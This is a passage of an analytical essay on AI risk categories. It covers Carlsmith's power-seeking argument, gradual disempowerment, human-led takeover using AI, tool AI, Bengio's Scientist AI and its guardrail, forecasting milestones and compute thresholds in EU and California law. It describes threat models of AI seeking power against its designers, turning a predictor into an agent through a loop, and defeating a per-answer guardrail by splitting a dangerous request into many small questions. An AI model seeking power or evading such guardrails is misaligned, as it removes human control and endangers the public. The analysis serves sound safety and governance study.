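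It is hard to say which APS condition this route lacks. A program that sets prices or screens job applicants may lack both planning and strategic awareness, but a system that could replace most executives and officials would probably have both. The route doesn't include the later step in Carlsmith's argument, where systems seek power against their designers' wishes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent the problem.

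Carlsmith's reply is much weaker here. The systems wouldn't defend their position, but the companies and investors who profited from them might. Economic growth could hide the problem, and a firm or country that slowed down on its own would fall behind. The loss could also become permanent, because the usual means of correction would stop working. For example, workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if the employer doesn't need them.

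Jedlička thinks this account treats technology as the main force in history and people as passive. He cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also expects public resistance, perhaps even major social conflict, before AI becomes as dominant as Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

"Gradual Disempowerment" considers resistance, but argues that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies can use economic power to weaken political and cultural opposition. The paper and those who expect resistance to succeed could both be right about different stages. Workers and voters have a lot of influence while institutions still need them, so early resistance could change the outcome. The danger is that most people won't see a reason to resist while their incomes are rising.

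### People who do the planning

A small group could also seize power using AI that doesn't plan, by doing the planning themselves. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, shows a similar division of labour between people and software on a small scale. It sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing the attack.

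With far more capable AI, the group could ask it for ways to break into a rival's computers, persuasive messages for particular officials, and forecasts of how the public would respond. The group's members would decide when to act and when to hide. The AI would need advanced capability, but it would not need agentic planning or strategic awareness.

Carlsmith counts nations, corporations and other groups made up largely of people as human agents, even when they behave like a single agent. Under his terminology, this case is therefore still an exception, even if the people and their AI together meet all three APS conditions.

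People who used AI to seize power would have to recruit, communicate and move money, which would give police and intelligence agencies something to look for. They would also have limited time to supervise their machines, a limit that wouldn't apply to an AI that planned for itself. But a human-led takeover could come sooner, because it could be done with less capable AI.

Carlsmith's reply is not very reassuring here, because the people in charge would fight to keep their power even if the software didn't. It is less certain that they could keep it forever, since dictators die and depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. Replacing those soldiers and officials with AI would remove one of the main checks on a regime. Kulveit and colleagues raise this concern about institutions that no longer need people.

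### Comprehensive AI services

Some researchers hope to get the benefits of advanced AI without building APS systems. In Drexler's 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of services replaces the single general agent, and each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services help develop new ones, so the collection can expand to almost any kind of work. AI could speed up AI research this way without any single system working to improve itself.

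For example, a city that wanted a bridge could use one service to propose designs, another to test them in simulation and a third to estimate costs. Officials would choose a design, and each service would stop when its task was done. None would need a lasting goal or any understanding of political power.

The dispute is over whether such a collection is itself an APS system. Carlsmith thinks parts that don't plan can form a system that does, as in his example of an automated chief executive. Whether a collection of services is an agent depends on how people connect them. Suppose the city links the bridge services to a program that continually commissions new projects to maximise toll revenue. The city then adds a service that predicts how politicians will respond to donations, and the program uses those predictions to choose its next step. The combined system now plans with some awareness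 of power, although the original services haven't changed.

A marketplace of AI services owned by competing firms probably wouldn't be an APS system, because no single objective would guide the whole. But it could still lead to gradual disempowerment. An economy in which bounded services do nearly all the work is close to the one Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Carlsmith thinks non-APS systems like these may help people manage any APS systems that appear. But a heavily automated economy could also help a power-seeking system, which might find automated factories and power stations easier to use than ones that depend on human workers.

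### Tool AI

In 2012 Karnofsky proposed a simpler distinction between an agent and a *tool*. Both might calculate which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows its findings to a person, who decides what to do. His standard example is Google Maps, which can find a better route than most drivers could but doesn't drive the car, so the driver is free to ignore the route.

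A tool of this kind could be extremely capable and know a great deal about power, but it would fail Carlsmith's planning condition as long as it didn't choose its answers to promote an objective of its own. It is supposed to be safe because a person decides whether to carry out its plans and can reject any that look dangerous.

The main objection to relying on AI tools that only give advice is that people usually want the result. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says of Google Maps that "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving". Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of serious accidents could slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it. A developer can also turn a tool into an agent by putting it in an agent loop.

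Whether a person who makes every final decision can prevent harm depends on whether they understand the AI tool's plan. A driver can easily see that a suggested route goes through a lake, but a minister who receives a thousand-page economic plan may have to either trust the tool that wrote it or go without its help.

### Scientist AI

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues is a more detailed attempt to separate intelligence from agency. They describe three "pillars of agency" and argue that an AI needs all three to cause the kind of loss of control they fear.

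| Pillar | Meaning | Treatment in Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Acquiring and using knowledge | Keep it |
| Affordances | Ways to act on the world | Restrict output to probabilities |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some outcomes to others | Eliminate it |

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The inference machine averages over the plausible theories instead of picking one. If two equally plausible theories put the risk of an experiment at 40% and 0%, the system should report 20%. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a lasting goal to develop.

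*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, including text by people who lie or want to stay alive. The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, would instead learn from data that distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A lie in the data would then be evidence about the person who told it rather than an example to copy.

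Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause after release. The Predictor can still forecast those consequences when asked.

A Scientist AI would have advanced capability but, if the design worked, no agentic planning. Under Carlsmith's definition, it would also lack strategic awareness, which only a planner can have. But its world model would probably contain the relevant knowledge, since it couldn't predict politics or war without understanding power.

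This makes conversion into an agent a serious concern. The 2025 paper describes how a user could convert the Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly querying it in a loop about what an agent would do to achieve a goal. The combined system could then have all three APS properties, even though the Predictor inside it hadn't changed.

### The guardrail

Bengio and colleagues propose using the Predictor to check its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software would compare two estimates:

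Increase in risk = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

- p₁ is the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer.
- p₀ is the probability of that harm if it withholds the answer.
- ln is the natural logarithm, so the formula measures the change in the log-odds of harm.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by Bengio's research organisation LawZero, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm. If the risk would otherwise be 1%, a figure added here for illustration, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the system would refuse to answer.

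Checking answers one at a time isn't enough, because small risks can add up across answers. Suppose someone splits a dangerous project into 100 questions, and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1. If the increases add up, they total 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest setting a total risk budget for all the answers.

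The safety argument for Scientist AI covers only dangerous goals that arise inside the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and interactions between several Predictors. A guardrail could block some misuse, but it would not stop someone who had a copy of the Predictor and turned the guardrail off. A successful Scientist AI could therefore greatly reduce the risk from unintended agency but leave much of the risk from misuse, correlated failures and gradual disempowerment.

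### Could a predictor become an agent?

A predictor can influence the world even if its only aim is accuracy. Jedlička describes the classic case of a bank that fails because customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A trusted AI that predicted failure might cause those withdrawals, while a prediction that the bank would survive could also come true. Since both answers would be accurate, a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy.

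To deal with this, the 2025 proposal changes the question to what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The bank's customers then couldn't react to the prediction, so the question should have only one correct answer. This works for forecasting, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after a public announcement.

Planning might also emerge as a byproduct of training, as Carlsmith warned. Bengio and colleagues reply that their method favours simple theories, much as Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments. Adding even 10 bits of "agentic instructions" to a theory would make it 1,024 times less likely. They also expect a hidden agenda to use up computing power and make the system's predictions worse.

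That argument is good against a goal that contributes nothing to accuracy, but weaker against planning that improves predictions enough to make up for the extra complexity. Such planning might concern only the system's own reasoning and have no objective in the outside world. It is harder to say whether training can reliably produce this harmless kind of planning without also producing the kind that does have such an objective.

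The 2026 paper addresses this with a mathematical bound:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

- A *dangerous* Predictor is one that, even with the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit.
- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training error, before training begins.
- C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within such a group.

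If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging dangerous answers to be safe. They expect C to be small because training never rewards those errors for their effects.

The inequality follows easily from the assumptions, so the dispute is about how large C and R are, and nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. C could be much larger than Bengio and colleagues expect if planning towards real-world goals improves accuracy.

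Demand for agents affects this project too. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that developers could use the same kind of mathematics to build an agent on top of the non-agentic Predictor, with similar guarantees. That would answer the objection that a pure predictor isn't useful enough, but a sufficiently capable agent would be an APS system. Because it could plan, its safety would have to come from its honesty and its guardrail. The proof in the 2026 paper, published three months after the interview, doesn't cover the safety of such agents. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced AI is improving quickly and is expensive to match.

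## How much does the choice of category change a forecast?

A forecast gives a date for a particular kind of AI. Choosing a different category, or sometimes just changing the wording slightly, can move that date by decades even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents forecast when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the *full automation of labour*, when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about when this would become feasible,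 not when employers would adopt it, and both excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to beat them at every occupation. HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation, so if anything it should arrive later than the automation of all occupations. Yet the researchers expected HLMI 69 years earlier. That gap is about five times the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time.

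Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap. The questions differed in more than their definitions, because people asked about full automation considered several particular occupations before forecasting it. Thinking about a surgeon's job may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" did not. If so, much of the gap reflects how people imagined the two milestones rather than what they believed about machines.

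These dates are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them before today's agents existed. A later survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, was about methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure also depends on how respondents define AGI. Two people who expect the same machines could answer differently if one thinks AGI must learn as people do and the other only requires it to do useful work.

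### What each category is for

Forecasters have proposed many alternatives to AGI, usually because they wanted to answer a particular question.

| Category | Trigger | Intended use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | A change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Long-range planning | Depends on adoption, and may be clear only afterwards |
| PASTA | AI automates the human work behind science and technology | Explaining how AI could cause explosive change | Physical experiments may still be slow |
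| HLMI | Machines beat workers at every task | Expert surveys | One stubborn task can delay it |
| Full automation of labour | Machines beat workers at every occupation | Expert surveys | Answers conflict with those for HLMI |
| Powerful AI | AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks | Describing what AI could do for society | Combines abilities that may arrive years apart |
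| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Forecasting faster AI research | Outsiders can't observe the preference |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Forecasting faster AI research | The choice is hypothetical |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Marking a stage before superintelligence | Requires tests in nearly every field |
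| APS system | Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | Estimating the risk from power-seeking | Sets no clear minimum for capability |

TAI is the only category in the table that depends on what society does with the technology. If AI that could transform the economy exists in 2028, but regulation and factory construction delay its effects by ten years, the correct forecast for TAI is 2038. AISafety.info gives Ajeya Cotra's example of a system that would have a large enough effect, a "virtual professional" that can do most remote jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has similarly tied AGI to 10% economic growth, according to *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing on METR's website.

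Karnofsky, who defined TAI, introduced PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") in 2021 to describe a possible cause of such a change. He argues that automating research would be enough for explosive effects, even if the AI didn't qualify as AGI. A system that designed better batteries and computer chips could count towards PASTA while being very bad at comforting a patient, whereas HLMI would require it to do both.

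Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Besides having the abilities in the table, it can use a computer as a remote worker would. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. The best models of late 2026 partly fit this description because they have helped to prove famous theorems. But they fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's tests, so a forecaster could score Amodei's prediction as right or wrong.

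The last few milestones before APS come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the automated coder to superintelligence. The definition of an automated coder compares AI without human programmers to human programmers without AI. A company could therefore have an automated coder and still employ programmers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone. Any mass layoffs of programmers could come years after the milestone.

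### Two Metaculus questions about AGI

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about when developers will announce a general AI system, one with stricter requirements than the other. For each question, a single system must meet all the requirements.

| Type of test | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
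| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on a wide-ranging academic test, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Practical skill | Exploring every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions; solving 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |

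During 2025, the median forecast was in the later 2020s for the weaker question and the early 2030s for the stronger one. Part of that gap exists because the stronger question requires a robot to build a model car. If AI met every other requirement in 2027 but no robot could build the car until 2032, the answer to the stronger question would be 2032. An employer who used that date to plan for the automation of office work would be five years late.

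Adding requirements to a milestone delays it, even when each one seems easy. Suppose each of four requirements has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If they are independent, the probability that AI meets all four is only 41%. In practice they are probably correlated, because a better model improves at several things at once, so the probability would lie between 41% and 80%.

A different problem with the weaker question is that somebody has to run the tests. The Loebner competition was last held in 2019, so a system might meet the conditions for years before anyone showed that it did.

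Richard Ngo's *t-AGI* framework replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale based on how long a task would take a person. AISafety.info describes a "1-second AGI", which can do most things that take a person a second, such as recognising objects in a picture, and a "1-month AGI", which could develop a new app. Under this framework, a forecaster would give a date for each task length instead of one date for AGI.

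### Moving the threshold for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project originally forecast when the automated coder would arrive using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. This requires separate judgements about how fast horizons are growing and how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Partly for these reasons, his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

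A simplified calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the current horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. The automated coder would then be this far away:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One working year | 60 months | 44 months |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 25 months. The lower threshold accounts for 6 to 9 of those months, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo changed his view of which test result would correspond to an automated coder, but kept the same definition of one.

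Nobody knows what the right threshold is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, by estimating how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. For example, if programmers now work twice as fast with AI and an automated coder would make them nine times as fast, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings.

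METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying so heavily on time horizons. One parameter in that model sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a 21-year difference that comes from assumptions about progress, with the category unchanged. METR's alternative model leaves out time horizons, but it also forecasts a different milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, so its date of about 2032 neither confirms nor contradicts a date for the automated coder.

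Which of two forecasters has shorter timelines can depend on the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was close to Lifland on two milestones, but expected the automated coder sooner than he did and TED-AI later.

### What the reviews of Carlsmith's report can show

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report each estimated the probability that APS systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, which is the first of his six premises. Most also estimated the overall probability of catastrophe.

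| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Above 77% |
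| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Above 99% | Below 0.001% |

The reviewers all had the same written definition, so the spread in the first column must come from how they read it and what they believed about progress. Wallace's low figure seems to come mostly from his beliefs about progress. He expected AI to take longer, and suspected that people couldn't build APS systems without first understanding AI goals much better. The computer scientist, who was hesitant about the definition, may have read it loosely enough to cover systems that were nearly available. But it isn't clear whether that reviewer meant above 99% or above 0.99%, so the top of the range may be a misunderstanding.

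People with a low threshold would be counting weaker systems, so if different readings explained most of the spread, they should have given a high first probability and a low probability of later disaster. The computer scientist fits this pattern. Wallace fits the reverse pattern, giving a 75% chance that serious failures would grow until people lost power permanently. But Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave low figures for both, while Kokotajlo gave high figures for both. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and they didn't all answer at the same time. Levinstein's review was published in 2023, two years after Carlsmith's draft.

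A better test would have each reviewer classify the same list of systems before giving a probability. If two reviewers agreed about every system but still gave 10% and 90%, they would be disagreeing about AI progress.

Differences over the first premise explain little of the disagreement about catastrophe. If Carlsmith's other five credences are unchanged, Wallace's 10% for the first premise gives a 0.8% probability of catastrophe, and 99% gives 7.8%. These results differ by a factor of ten, while the reviewers' own totals differ by a factor of more than three million. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probability for APS systems, but their estimates of catastrophe are near opposite ends of the range. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low.

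A forecast also depends on which catastrophes it counts. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining risk from misaligned AI narrowly moves some dangers into the broader category of AI risk, which lowers the estimate without making the world safer. The commenter suggested adding a broader estimate alongside the narrow one. Lifland did this in his review, giving 30% for the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

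### Why analysts track the automation of AI research

Some analysts now measure how much AI contributes to AI research. If AI speeds up that research, most other milestones will arrive sooner, however one defines them. Analysts can also measure this contribution without first agreeing on what counts as AGI.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. The estimate depends on how Anthropic's own models rated who was leading the work.

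Other measures of automation give very different impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. It also describes how employees progress from tasks specified by someone else, such as fixing a broken export button, to investigating why a network is slow, and eventually to deciding what a team should build. An AI could write nearly all the code while people still made every decision about what to build. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition of AI research similarly affects which country appears to be ahead.

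We can't work out how much faster research is going from AI's share of the work alone. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The actual speed-up could be much larger if AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people spend time checking AI's mistakes.

METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to try to estimate directly how much the company's AI development had sped up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on benchmarks over the past year matched that of the previous two years combined. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the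 reason, and its best guess was that AI itself caused much of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

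The estimate has already changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the overall rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029.

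Here the definition stayed the same and the evidence changed the date, but that evidence may cover only part of the milestone. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose which problems to work on and interpret ambiguous results. If progress on that kind of work has not accelerated, 2027 is too early.

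## Where do laws, contracts and company safety policies draw the line?

Laws need more precise categories than forecasts do, because a regulator who wants to fine a company has to show that its model falls within the law. Legislators have therefore mostly avoided terms such as AGI and instead classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to check but only loosely related to what a model can do. Contracts and company policies have tried other tests.

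### What makes a legal category workable

The review by the Institute for Law & AI takes six requirements for legal definitions from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review adds "ex ante clarity", which means a developer should be able to tell before releasing a model, and ideally before building it, whether the law will cover it.

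It can be hard to write a rule that is both precise and lasting. A numerical limit is precise but goes out of date. A phrase like "AI that could endanger the public" stays relevant for longer, but two inspectors could disagree about whether it covers a particular model.

The American export controls of the 1990s show how a numerical threshold can become outdated. The initial limit for a "high-performance computer" was 195 million theoretical operations per second. If an office computer of the time managed 13 million and speeds doubled every 18 months, an ordinary office machine would exceed the limit after four doublings, or six years. Despite frequent revisions, the controls became less effective at keeping powerful computing away from adversaries. The Institute for Law & AI adds that they may have harmed national security by holding back American technology companies.

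The review calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". It happens when a law regulates something measurable as a proxy for what legislators care about, and the proxy becomes less accurate over time.

A law about AGI would have a different problem, since there is no agreed way to tell when a system qualifies. People also tend to think of "real AGI" as still to come, no matter which systems are already in use, so a legal duty that began with AGI might never take effect. Such a law would also miss dangerous systems that aren't general.

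For regulation, the review leans towards terms such as "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model", because examples of both already exist. But it doesn't conclude that policymakers should avoid the term "AGI" altogether. Governments already have policies on "energy" and "the environment", which also have fuzzy boundaries, and talking about AGI lets the public debate a goal that AI companies openly pursue.

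### General-purpose AI in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The Act doesn't require a model to match the breadth of human abilities, so the models behind the chatbots of 2023 could qualify whether or not they counted as AGI.

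The word "significant" doesn't specify how general a model must be. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical indicator. A model probably counts as general enough if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Developers can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

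Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and for a language model the pieces of data are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Training a fairly small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold.

The indicator has exceptions. In the guidelines' example, a model that only transcribes speech wouldn't count as general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is unusually general. These exceptions make the definition more accurate, but developers of unusual models have a harder time predicting whether it covers them.

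*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Burden and colleagues to test generality directly instead, using four groups of abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, forming concepts and learning, and reasoning with logic and numbers. This test is closer to the Act's wording, but a developer can't run it until the model exists.

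Companies have further duties if their general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, including testing it for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act bases this category on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed that, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

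A company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can consider the model's autonomy, access to tools and ability to learn new tasks when doing so. Agency can therefore affect a model's legal status in Europe, though no one has to prove that the model plans.

### Models, systems and agent loops

Compute thresholds apply to models, while the APS conditions apply to systems, so an agent loop can make a model much more capable without bringing it any closer to a threshold.

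The law doesn't always clearly distinguish AI models from AI systems. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. The EU gives model providers and system providers different duties, yet it defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model". Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

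The distinction between a model and the application built on it can decide who is responsible for harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. By similar reasoning, a company that built a dangerous agent from a harmless model might be responsible for the agent, even if neither met the law's compute threshold.

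### California's frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a higher threshold than the EU does. According to the National Law Review, a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *foundation model* is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, so generality is part of this definition too.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue doesn't measure danger, but the threshold spares small firms and universities the most expensive duties.

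| Rule | Training operations | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI model | 10²³, plus certain kinds of output | Indicates that the model qualifies |
| EU systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption that the company can dispute |
| California frontier model (SB 53) | 10²⁶ | Meets the definition, if it is a foundation model |
| California bill AB 1 | 10²⁵ | Would replace the current threshold |

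Developers can generally tell before training starts whether they will meet the California threshold, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. The threshold is harder to adjust. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations instead. If the department finds that the threshold no longer works, the legislature still has to pass a new law. In Europe, the Commission can itself amend the systemic-risk threshold, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

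The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). SB 53 gives the department criteria for a better definition, which resemble those of the Institute for Law & AI. The test should be simple, developers should be able to find out early whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

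### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

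By California's definition, then, some of the most capable models of 2026 weren't frontier models. A company that had trained only such models wouldn't be a frontier developer, however dangerous the models were.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since training one frontier model is enough to qualify. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. But SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so Anthropic could release a highly capable model trained below the compute threshold without having to publish a report.

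The export controls failed because ordinary computers became faster. A limit on training compute can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper, because companies may use more than 10²⁶ operations for unremarkable models. Better training methods can create the opposite problem by letting developers reach a dangerous level of capability with too little compute for the law to apply. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later.

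Lowering the threshold would help for a while. On 7 December 2026, a California legislator introduced AB 1, which would lower it to 10²⁵ (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). At the rate in the example, two years of progress would nearly cancel the reduction. backslashN raises a larger worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring big computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

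Compute is also hard to verify. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that outsiders' estimates of the compute used for Claude models had usually been too high. Unless a developer discloses its figures or lets someone inspect them, a regulator could easily put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt limits based partly on *loss*, a measure of prediction error often expressed as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely next tokens. A developer could stay under a compute limit by making pretraining more efficient, but this wouldn't get around a limit on loss, because more efficient pretraining also lowers the model's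 loss.

But the measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits, because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers could easily game it. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could keep improving an agent's planning without changing its pretraining loss.

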